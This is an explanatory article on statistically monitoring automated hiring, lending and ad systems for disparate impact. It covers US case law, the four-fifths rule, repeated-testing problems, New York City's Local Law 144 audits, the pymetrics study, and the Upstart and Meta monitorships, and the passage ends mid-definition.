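# Sequential statistical monitoring for disparate impact in live AI decisions

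## Disparate impact and the problem of repeated testing

Sequential statistical monitoring for disparate impact means repeatedly testing an automated decision system while it runs, to detect whether its decisions on matters such as jobs, loans or medical care have begun to fall harder on one group of people than on another. The usual alternative is a periodic audit, which checks the data at fixed dates, each time covering the period since the last audit. The methods used in sequential monitoring are older than automated decision systems. Factory engineers drew control charts to notice when a machine had slipped out of adjustment, and from the 1940s statisticians, Abraham Wald among the first, developed tests that an analyst can update with each new observation.

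In American law, a practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but burdens one protected group, such as a race or sex, more than another, whatever the intent. Disparate treatment, by contrast, is intentional discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court described both as violations of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on workplace discrimination.

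The founding case on disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company because neither requirement had much to do with job performance and both disproportionately disadvantaged Black applicants and employees. (This history comes from the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that declares the current federal guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional, though Title VII itself remains in force.) The definition of disparate impact doesn't require a human decision-maker, and federal agencies took the position in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition,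 Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing law covers software like any other practice.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Measuring disparate impact begins with each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who get the favourable decision. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The table shows invented figures for one month at an employer that screens applicants with software.

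| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| B | 100 | 38 | 38% | 0.76 |
| C | 20 | 7 | 35% | 0.70 |

Groups B and C both fail the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (used here to mean disparate impact). The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The text published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) allows exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap may count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies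 may consider evidence from a longer period, which in practice means waiting for more applicants.

Even a ratio that holds up under all these checks is only the start of an inquiry. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) makes this point in its title. The Office of Legal Counsel describes three steps for a Title VII disparate-impact claim that reaches trial. First, the complaining party must show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. The employer may then answer that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the complaining party can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

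Showing that a particular practice caused a disparity is difficult. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the evidence was that an Alaskan salmon cannery had mostly nonwhite workers on the cannery line and mostly white workers in its other jobs. The Supreme Court held that these raw percentages did not make a case unless the workers could name the hiring practice that produced them. A monitoring system measures the same kind of percentages. It can show that they have changed and roughly when, but people still have to argue about the cause.

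Responding to a false alarm carries its own legal risk. In *Ricci*, New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better on it. The Court found that this was itself disparate treatment, since the city had no strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate-impact suit. An employer that responds to a chance fluctuation by adjusting results by race may therefore violate Title VII's ban on disparate treatment.

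The impact ratio also depends heavily on which applications go into it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses about 4.2 million real applications that pymetrics, a vendor of game-based hiring tests, screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Among the 40% of applicants who reported their race, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is well above the 0.8 threshold. But the US guidelines apply job by job. When each position was tested separately, 10.6% of those with enough data showed adverse impact on Black applicants, defined as a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference. That share is corrected for running hundreds of tests at once; without the correction, it was 17.6%. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions that showed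 adverse impact.

### Statistical parity and equal opportunity

The impact ratio compares selection rates, so it goes with the fairness measure called statistical parity: equal selection rates across groups. A second common measure, equal opportunity, asks for equal selection rates among those who truly qualify. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, treat both as statements about two averages. Write D for the decision (1 if favourable), G for the group and Y for the true outcome (1 if the person qualifies). Then

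- statistical parity means E[D | G = 0] = E[D | G = 1];
- equal opportunity means E[D | G = 0, Y = 1] = E[D | G = 1, Y = 1].

A system can satisfy equal opportunity and still fail the four-fifths rule. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another qualify for a loan, and the software approves exactly those who qualify. Equal opportunity holds because everyone who qualifies gets the loan. But the impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67, which is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

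For monitoring, statistical parity and equal opportunity differ mainly in when they can be checked. A lender can check statistical parity on the day it makes its decisions, provided it knows which group each applicant belongs to. Equal opportunity also requires Y, whether the borrower repays, which the lender learns only after months or years and may never learn for applicants it rejected. A monitor for equal opportunity therefore measures how the system behaved some time ago, often for only some of the applicants.

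### Why small groups fall below 0.8 by chance

A gap in one month's figures may come from the system or from chance. Statistical tests start from a null hypothesis, here the assumption that the system is fair in whichever sense the analyst has chosen. The false alarm level, often 5% by convention, is the probability that the test raises an alarm when the null hypothesis is true. Power is the probability that the test raises an alarm when the disparity is real.

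The test that Bommasani and colleagues used is a standard one. With selection rates s₁ and s₂, group sizes n₁ and n₂, and p for the selection rate in the two groups combined, it computes

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

and calls the gap significant when z is at least 1.96. In the table above, group B against group A gives z = 2.15. Group C against group A gives z = 1.31. Group C has the worse impact ratio and the weaker evidence, because seven selections out of twenty could easily have been nine or ten.

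How easily? Suppose the software really does select 50% of everyone, and treat group A's measured rate as exact. A group with 20 applicants lands below 0.8 whenever the software selects seven or fewer of them, which happens by chance in about 13% of months. With 100 applicants the figure drops to about 2%. Lower selection rates make matters worse: if the software selects only 10% of everyone, a group of 100 falls below 0.8 about a fifth of the time. (These numbers flatter the rule slightly. The comparison is always with the most-selected group, and with several groups in play the top one has often had some luck of its own.)

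The four-fifths rule alone does not account for any of this. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a study of whether AI agents discriminate when they act, found that one of its thirty-four comparisons fell below the threshold, with selection rates of 50.0% and 64.6%, a ratio of 0.77. The gap also passed a separate significance test, but the researchers still called it a screening statistic because it was based on two dozen invented profiles and the rule is easily triggered in samples that small.

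The test is also more likely to miss a real disparity when a group is small. Suppose group C's true selection rate has fallen to 35% while group A's stays at 50%. With 20 applicants from group C in the month, the z-test has a power of about 25%, so it misses this serious disparity about three times in four. With 100 applicants, the power rises to roughly 77%.

Very large groups create a different problem. More than 100,000 applicants in the pymetrics data identified themselves as Black, so a gap of six percentage points is far larger than chance would plausibly produce, even though the impact ratio passes. With enough data, a test of exact equality will flag even differences too small to matter. Some tests therefore set a tolerance, the largest acceptable gap, and raise an alarm only on evidence that the true gap is larger. According to *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*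 (2026), most existing fairness tests set no tolerance and assume a fixed dataset that the analyst examines once.

### How a fair system stops being fair

A single examination is not enough because systems drift after launch, in at least three ways. The vendor may update the model, such as by retraining it on newer data. The population may change, as when an employer starts advertising in another region and attracts applicants very different from the people in the training data. The system's own decisions may also feed back into its data. For example, a lender that rejects most applicants from a group stops learning which of them would have repaid.

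Ordinary engineering practice does not reliably catch this. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) finds that the available tools fall short of what is needed. A well-known checklist of 28 tests for production machine learning includes seven for monitoring, none of which covers fairness. AIF360 and Fairlearn, two popular free toolkits, measure a model's bias at a single point in time. Amazon does sell a monitor, SageMaker Clarify, that recomputes bias measures on each new window of live data and sends an alert when the window's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range.

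A yearly audit has plenty of data, but it can detect a problem months after it began. Suppose that group B again has 100 applicants a month, and a model update on 1 February cuts its selection rate from 50% to 35%. By the end of December, the software has rejected about 165 people whom the old version would have selected. An alarm after two months would have limited the number to about 30. The auditor can order a repair in January, but by then the employer has filled the jobs, and most of those 165 people will never learn about the problem.

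In hiring, too, it may well be that no person looked at the application. The average position in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications, and Bommasani and colleagues treat a "do not recommend" as a rejection because no hiring manager can read that many. Forty-two of the models screened applicants for more than one company, so a single faulty model could shut the same person out of several firms. pymetrics also kept each applicant's game results and reused them for any further application within 330 days.

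### What peeking does

The obvious remedy is to run the audit's test more often. Say an employer runs the z-test at the 5% level every month, on that month's applicants alone, and the software is fair all year. Each test has a 95% chance of staying quiet. The chance that all twelve stay quiet is 0.95¹², or about 54%. So

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

and in about 46% of years an employer with perfectly fair software gets at least one false alarm. Quarterly tests would bring the figure down to 19%, and weekly ones would push it to 93%. The bare four-fifths rule does worse than the z-test here. For the group with 20 applicants a month, at a true selection rate of 50% for everyone, a year has about an 82% chance of containing at least one month below 0.8.

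Statisticians use the term "peeking" for repeating a test designed for one look at the data, which makes false alarms more likely. Peeking also occurs when an analyst adds each month's data to the earlier data and retests all of it. Because these looks overlap, the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly, reaching about one in five after twelve looks that each add the same amount of data. But it keeps growing, and an analyst who keeps retesting the accumulated data at the 5% level will eventually get a significant result from a fair system.

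One valid correction is to divide the 5% among the tests. Twelve tests at 0.42% each keep the yearly chance of a false alarm below 5%. The threshold for z then rises from 1.96 to about 2.87, and each monthly test needs about 75% more applicants to keep a power of 80%. Small groups do not have these extra applicants. The analyst must also fix the number of tests in advance, which suits scheduled audits better than a live system, where a complaint may prompt an unplanned test.

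*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that update an estimate of bias after every decision, with two kinds of error bound. The weaker, pointwise bound holds at any one moment the analyst chooses in advance, while the stronger, uniform bound holds at all moments together. Analysts who watch the estimate and stop when it looks bad need the uniform bound, because they didn't choose the stopping time in advance.

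### Two promises about false alarms

In a sequential test, the analyst updates the result as data arrive and may stop at any time under a set rule. Each such method provides one of two guarantees about false alarms, which are easy to confuse because both are called false alarm control.

One promise is a bound on *ever* raising a false alarm. Chugg and colleagues define a sequential test at level α as one where, if the system is fair, the probability of an alarm at any time from the first decision onward is at most α. With α = 5%, at least nineteen out of twenty fair systems would never trigger it, even if their owners checked after every applicant forever. Methods of this sort are anytime-valid, meaning that they keep their error guarantee however often anyone checks the data and whenever the test stops. (The guarantee comes from a result called Ville's inequality. So far Chugg and colleagues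 have demonstrated their test on existing datasets and not on live decisions.)

Control charts usually guarantee only a long average time between false alarms. The standard measure is the average run length, the mean time until a chart raises an alarm when nothing has changed. The monthly z-test has an average run length of 20 months. A better chart might have an average run length of ten years, but if it takes one independent reading a month, the chance of a false alarm within ten years is still about 63%, and that chance approaches 100% as monitoring continues.

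The bound is preferable for some purposes, but it delays the detection of faults that begin late. A total false-alarm allowance of 5% has to cover every month the system will ever run, so the share left for any one month must shrink towards zero over the years. A disparity that starts in the fifth year may then need much more evidence to trigger an alarm than the same disparity in the first month, which lengthens the detection delay (the time, or number of decisions, between the start of a disparity and the alarm). A chart that allows an occasional false alarm can detect a new disparity about as quickly in its fifth year as in its first.

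The choice of guarantee depends largely on how the alarm will be used. If an alarm prompts an engineer to check last week's model update, a false one every few years does little harm. A regulator who plans to use the alarm as evidence against a company has much more reason to insist on the bound.

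## New York City's yearly bias audit of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is the clearest example of a legally required periodic audit. The city enacted it in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer may not screen people with an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and, at least ten business days before using the tool, notify candidates who live in the city. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

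### Who needs an audit

The law covers jobs tied to an office in the city, including fully remote ones, and it applies to promotions and early screening as well as final hiring decisions. Its definition of a covered tool is much narrower, since the software must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by people or drawn from other evidence.

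An employer whose recruiters weigh a software score equally with the résumé is therefore outside the law. Hardly anyone except the employer can know how much weight the score gets, and according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, companies essentially decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Only a company that decides it is covered has to publish figures, which a rejected applicant's lawyer can then read.

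The auditor must not have helped build or distribute the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial stake in either. The employer is responsible for getting the audit done, but a vendor can commission one audit for all its customers. A customer may rely on that audit if the customer contributed its own data or has never used the tool before.

### How the auditor computes the ratios

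For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor computes the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two (the "intersectional" categories, such as Hispanic women). The categories come from a federal reporting form with two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups, so there are fourteen combinations. These are some of the intersectional results in the rule's worked example.

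| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Asian women | 295 | 135 | 45.8% | 0.877 |
| Hispanic women | 190 | 82 | 43.2% | 0.827 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

In the same example, women have an impact ratio of 0.98 and no racial group falls below 0.84. Only the combined categories include a ratio under 0.8, for a group of seventeen people. One more selection would have raised that group's ratio to 0.90.

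The auditor may also leave out those 17 women, because they are about 0.7% of the 2,571 people in the data and the rule allows an auditor to drop any category that makes up less than 2%. The published summary must then justify the omission and still give the group's headcount and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio.

The 2% threshold is a problem because it is based on a group's share of applicants rather than the number of people in it. An auditor with 100,000 applications could omit a group of 1,900, which is plenty for a reliable estimate. In the rule's second worked example, which has 168 applicants, the auditor must report ratios for groups of only four people.

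That second example concerns a tool that gives each applicant a score for "culture fit". A scoring tool has no selections to count until someone sets a cut-off, so the rule supplies one, the median score of the whole sample. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. In the example, 75% of Hispanic men score above the median and 25% of Asian women do, which gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. (That is three women out of twelve.)

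Few employers invite the top half of their applicants to interview, and comparing groups at the median can miss a larger gap among the top scorers. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and their averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, so the audit reports a ratio of 0.85. If the employer invites only the top 5% of all applicants, it invites about 6% of the first group and 4% of the second, and the ratio of their interview rates is about 0.66.

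### What data the auditor may use

By default, the audit uses historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real candidates. An auditor may use test data instead when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit", a phrase the city has not defined. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), DCWP's published answers to common questions, leaves the judgment to the auditor. The phrase is odd because statisticians apply "significant" to a gap rather than to an audit, and an audit with plenty of data may find no significant gap.

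The rule allows audits to use test data instead of real decisions for more than a year in some cases. In one of its examples, an employment agency starts using a tool after an audit based on test data. A year later, the agency still has too few records of its own, so it may rely on test data again.

The department doesn't specify what period the historical data must cover. An audit may use several years of data, which can dilute the effect of a recent change, as long as the summary explains any limit the auditor set. The next audit's due date depends on the date of the last one, so a vendor can replace its model the day after an audit without making the next one due sooner.

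Auditors also must rely on the race and sex data that applicants volunteer. The city forbids them to infer a missing race, for example from a surname. Auditors leave people of unknown race or sex out of the ratios and report how many there were. In the first worked example, that is 250 people, or 9% of everyone the tool assessed. Real data can be much less complete. Most of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race.

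According to the rule, its calculations are consistent with the federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, but it sets no pass mark and attaches no consequence to a ratio below 0.8 or any other number. DCWP tells employers that Local Law 144 doesn't require them to act on a bad result, although federal, state and city discrimination laws might. DCWP enforces only the requirements for an audit and notices, and it refers complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

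### How enforcement has gone

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) was the first large check on compliance, and it came from outside government. The researchers had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites as a job-seeker would. The students found 18 posted audits and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not call the remaining employers violators, because an employer without a posted audit may have no covered tool, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. The title refers to this situation, in which an outsider can't tell whether an employer is complying with the law or evading it.

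Those counts date from the law's early days. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of DCWP, the agency that enforces the law, covering July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the procedures, placed test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies. DLA Piper reports that the hotline misrouted 75% of the test calls, which never reached DCWP. It also reports that DCWP had found one instance of non-compliance in the 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones.

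Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI, a consultancy that offers such audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. They add that the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, which Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. Both reviews therefore left out employers that had posted nothing, which made up about 95% of those in the 2024 survey.

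Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that DCWP was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, that the law had come without new resources, and that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints. The low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply, because a rejected applicant sees one decision and no selection rates, and may not know that software was involved. Even applicants who suspected a problem could have had trouble reporting it, since only about one in four of the Comptroller's test calls got through.

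Timko and Schmidt report that the department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violators without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

That was under the previous commissioner. *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a more aggressive agency under Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. DCWP now has a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. Algorithmic decision-making was among Levine's early priorities, along with pricing and subscriptions, and WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

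### A vendor that passes in aggregate and fails job by job

Better enforcement alone would not show whether these audits find disparities. The best evidence is the Stanford-led study of the vendor pymetrics by Bommasani and colleagues, because pymetrics took fairness seriously. It tried to remove bias from each model before release. Outside researchers funded by pymetrics inspected seven models and confirmed that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. The company's own published analysis, which pooled all applications, found no disparity that would prompt scrutiny under US guidelines.

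The company had applicants play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. The games contain no overt demographic information.

Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from the pooled figures, but not from individual positions. The table gives their findings by group for positions with at least 30 applicants of known race, after the correction for multiple tests.

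| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions showing adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Black men | 52.0% | 9.7% | 35.4% |
| Black women | 53.0% | 8.5% | 43.8% |

The last two rows use combined categories of race and sex, and the standard is the most-selected combination at each position. When all positions are pooled, Black women appear to fare slightly better than Black men, but nearly 44% of Black women's applications went to positions where the software's recommendations had an adverse impact on them. An auditor who added intersectional categories but still pooled the positions, as in New York's worked example, would miss this.

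If those positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most-selected racial group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have advanced. Among computer and mathematical jobs, 16.7% of positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 3.1% in sales. Even grouping positions by occupation hid most of this adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering, with fewer than a dozen positions, had a ratio below 0.8 as a group.

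These numbers come from one vendor with an unusual kind of test. The researchers applied an American standard to a worldwide pool of applicants, of whom only 16% gave the United States as their country and more than half gave none. They had no measure of the applicants' quality and did not see whom the employers finally hired. They do not conclude that any employer broke the law. The missing race data probably makes the count too low, because the analysis left out any position with fewer than 30 applicants of known race.

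The study does not establish why models that passed their fairness checks in training later failed with real applicants. One plausible reason is that the applicants for a given job differed from the people in the vendor's database, which no check made before launch can rule out.

### Why pooling hides gaps

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' plain-language account, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Such a tool can look fair on average because the two patterns cancel out.

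Pooling can also hide a disparity that runs the same way in every job. Write s for a group's selection rate at one position and w for the share of the group's applications that go to that position. The group's pooled selection rate is then the weighted sum

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … 

over all positions. Two groups can differ in S because the software treats them differently (the s terms) or because they apply for different jobs (the w terms). The pooled ratio mixes the two. In this invented example the software selects Black applicants at 70% of the White rate for both jobs.

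| | White applicants | Selected | Black applicants | Selected | Black impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 900 | 360 (40%) | 100 | 28 (28%) | 0.70 |
| Warehouse | 100 | 70 (70%) | 900 | 441 (49%) | 0.70 |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 430 (43.0%) | 1,000 | 469 (46.9%) | 1.00 |

Both gaps are statistically significant. But most Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, which selects a larger share of its applicants, so they have the highest selection rate in the pooled figures. This reversal is Simpson's paradox. In the pymetrics data, pooling averaged the bad ratios of a minority of positions with the acceptable ratios of the majority, so the overall ratio passed, but the gap did not reverse.

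New York's rules permit this kind of pooling. Under DCWP's guidance, companies can combine their data even if they used the tool to fill different types of positions, and the rule's first worked example merges records from several employers into one table. Bommasani and colleagues criticize that example and recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact position by position. Auditors can already do this, because the calculations the rule requires are a minimum.

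A good argument for pooling is that small samples are noisy and hundreds of separate tests will show some gaps by chance. But auditors can also test positions separately and correct for the number of tests. In the pymetrics study, most of the positions that showed adverse impact on Black applicants still did so after such a correction, which aims to keep the expected share of false findings among those flagged to at most 5%. A vendor with thousands of applications per position has enough data to test each one, but a firm that hires forty people a year does not, and a pooled audit may be the only kind that gives it any statistical power.

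However often an employer repeated its audit of each position, the results would not show what happens to one person across many employers. Among people who applied to ten pymetrics positions, 4% got no recommendation from any of them, which is more than independent decisions would produce. The researchers also analysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and there the rate of rejection everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. When they ran 939 real applicants through 495 pymetrics models, every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. In a more realistic simulation, however, an applicant needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently.

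### What other laws require

Federal policy has moved away from disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible and to make enforcing it a low priority. The EEOC then told its staff to close pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its fair-lending rules, and in December the Justice Department removed it from its regulations for organisations that receive federal money. The Office of Legal Counsel opinion described earlier followed in 2026.

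But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII themselves. Fourteen state attorneys general wrote in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* in September 2026 that neither the President nor an agency can rewrite what Congress has passed, and that state civil rights laws apply regardless. The guidance recommends data collection as one way to keep practices fair, but it expressly creates no new obligations and so adds no duty to monitor.

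The newer state laws mostly forbid discriminatory results and leave employers to decide how to look for them. Since January 2026, Illinois has made it a civil rights violation to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). The state also requires employers to notify workers about the AI, but not to audit it. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, also requires notices but not audits, though a court may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when it weighs a claim. California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, do not require testing either, but the quality and recency of any testing can count for or against an employer in a dispute. Employers there must keep the relevant records for four years.

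Colorado went further in 2024 with an AI act that required companies using high-risk systems to review each one for discrimination at least once a year. Legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026 to give themselves time to rewrite it, so the 2024 text shows what such a duty might look like but may not match Colorado's current requirements.

| Law | Repeated checks | Statistical method named |
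|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yearly audit | Impact ratios, with no significance test or pass mark |
| Illinois, AI amendments | None required | None |
| Connecticut, from October 2027 | None required; testing may count as evidence | None |
| California, 2025 regulations | None required; testing may count as evidence | None |
| Colorado, 2024 text | Yearly review | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Throughout the system's life | None |

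Only the European Union's AI Act contains a duty that resembles continuous monitoring. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, to collect and analyse performance data for as long as a system is in use, and to judge from the data whether it still meets the act's requirements. The duty was due to start for hiring tools on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027. Article 72 does not set a false alarm rate, a tolerance or an interval between checks. Each provider writes its own monitoring plan and can choose between a yearly table of ratios and a sequential test.

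## Independent monitors for Upstart's loans and Meta's housing ads

Upstart, an online lending platform, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, have each let outsiders check a live system for disparities several times. Upstart agreed to a monitor after a dispute with two advocacy groups, and Meta accepted one to settle a federal lawsuit. Both arrangements went further than New York City's yearly audit, though neither used a sequential test. Both relied on estimates of people's race because neither company recorded it.

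### How Upstart came to have a monitor

Upstart's software predicts whether a borrower will default or repay early and uses the prediction to set an interest rate. It declines applicants if their rate is above the maximum of every lender whose basic requirements they meet. The predictions draw on unusual data, including where the applicant went to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges paid more than similar borrowers from other schools. Upstart disputed this, but it stopped grouping colleges by average SAT and ACT scores. In December 2020 it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor. This history comes from Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the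 last of four reports under that title.

The monitor simulated lending decisions rather than counting actual loans. It ran a quarter's applicants through the model, assigned everyone the same loan amount and term, and applied the limits of one representative bank. The results therefore describe the model more than the loans people received. The monitor also did not adjust for credit scores or similar criteria, because these can cause a disparity that a different model would avoid.

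The monitor measured disparities in approvals with the impact ratio and disparities in interest rates with the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average rates divided by the standard deviation across all applicants. It counted a disparity only if it was statistically significant at roughly the 5% level and large enough to matter in practice, meaning an impact ratio below 0.90 or a standardized difference above 0.30. One of the monitor's analyses used 567,000 applicants from a single quarter. In a sample that large, even small disparities are usually statistically significant, so the size thresholds probably determined most of the results.

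The 0.90 threshold is stricter than the four-fifths rule. Relman Colfax (2021) argued that a lender can adjust an automated credit model and predict the effect much more easily than an employer can with a typical hiring test, so a smaller gap justifies looking for a better model. A threshold also keeps trivial gaps from blocking large improvements. In the firm's hypothetical example, a new model raises the impact ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. Without a threshold, the small drop for women might rule out the new model.

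Black applicants' ratio was below the 0.90 threshold in the first and third quarters of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022. Women's ratio was slightly unfavorable in the first quarter of both years but stayed above the threshold. Hispanic applicants' ratio was favorable in early 2021 and unfavorable a year later, though still above 0.90. The 2022 results are Upstart's own, and the monitor did not replicate them. No gap in interest rates reached 0.30.

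Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. The monitor agreed that such gaps are common in credit models and did not treat this one as proof of a violation, but under its method the gap still required a search for a less discriminatory model.

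### The dispute over alternative models

Relman Colfax searched for alternative models by dropping combinations of variables and changing the training settings. It judged accuracy by Upstart's error score, which reflects both default and early repayment. To estimate this score, an analyst trains the model on four-fifths of the loans, tests it on the rest, and repeats this until each fifth has served as the test set. The average of the five results had a standard error of 10 points, so Relman Colfax (2022) treated an alternative as accurate enough if its score was at most 10 points worse than the existing model's.

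| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score compared with the existing model | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The last two rows assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which the monitor knew was false. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, which predicted defaults as accurately as the existing model. Model 2's extra error presumably came from predicting early repayment.

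Upstart objected to the 10-point allowance. When it considers a new model, it runs both models on the same test sets, at least 15 times, and examines the differences. A batch of loans that is hard to predict hurts both models, so much of the variation cancels out, and the comparison can detect a difference much smaller than 10 points. This is the better way to find out which model is more accurate. But a difference can be real and still too small to matter, which was the monitor's point. In one experiment, a less discriminatory model scored 8.9 points worse on loans from the period used in training but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. (Some later data had influenced the choice of variables, so the firm interpreted the result with caution.)

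One weakness of the monitor's rule is that the allowance depends on how much testing the analyst does. Relman Colfax estimated that with 15 tests instead of five, the allowance would shrink to about 5 points and Model 2 would barely pass. With enough data, Model 2 would fail even though its cost to the business would be the same. An allowance set in dollars or defaults would avoid this.

The two sides never agreed. Upstart adopted the 0.90 threshold and strengthened the disparate impact testing it does before every model update. However, citing operational costs, it planned to use its newest method of reducing disparities mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80. Model 2 was never a real option because Upstart had updated its model before the monitor finished the analysis.

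### How Meta adjusts an ad while it runs

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms for choosing who sees housing ads relied partly on traits such as race and sex. Under the settlement, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Fair Housing Act. It also dropped a tool that showed ads to people who resembled other users, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System.

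Meta's system compares an ad's eligible audience, the users who fit the advertiser's targeting choices, with its actual audience. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) explains that the system waits until enough people have seen the ad and then measures the audience's makeup by group. If the two audiences differ, machine learning in the delivery system changes who sees the ad next. The system keeps measuring and adjusting for the whole campaign. Meta launched it for US housing ads in January 2023 and extended it to job and credit ads that October.

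The settlement calls the gap between the two audiences the variance, which here is not the usual statistical variance. If p is a group's share of the eligible audience and q is its share of the impressions (the number of times the ad appeared), then

variance = ½ × the sum of |p − q| over all groups.

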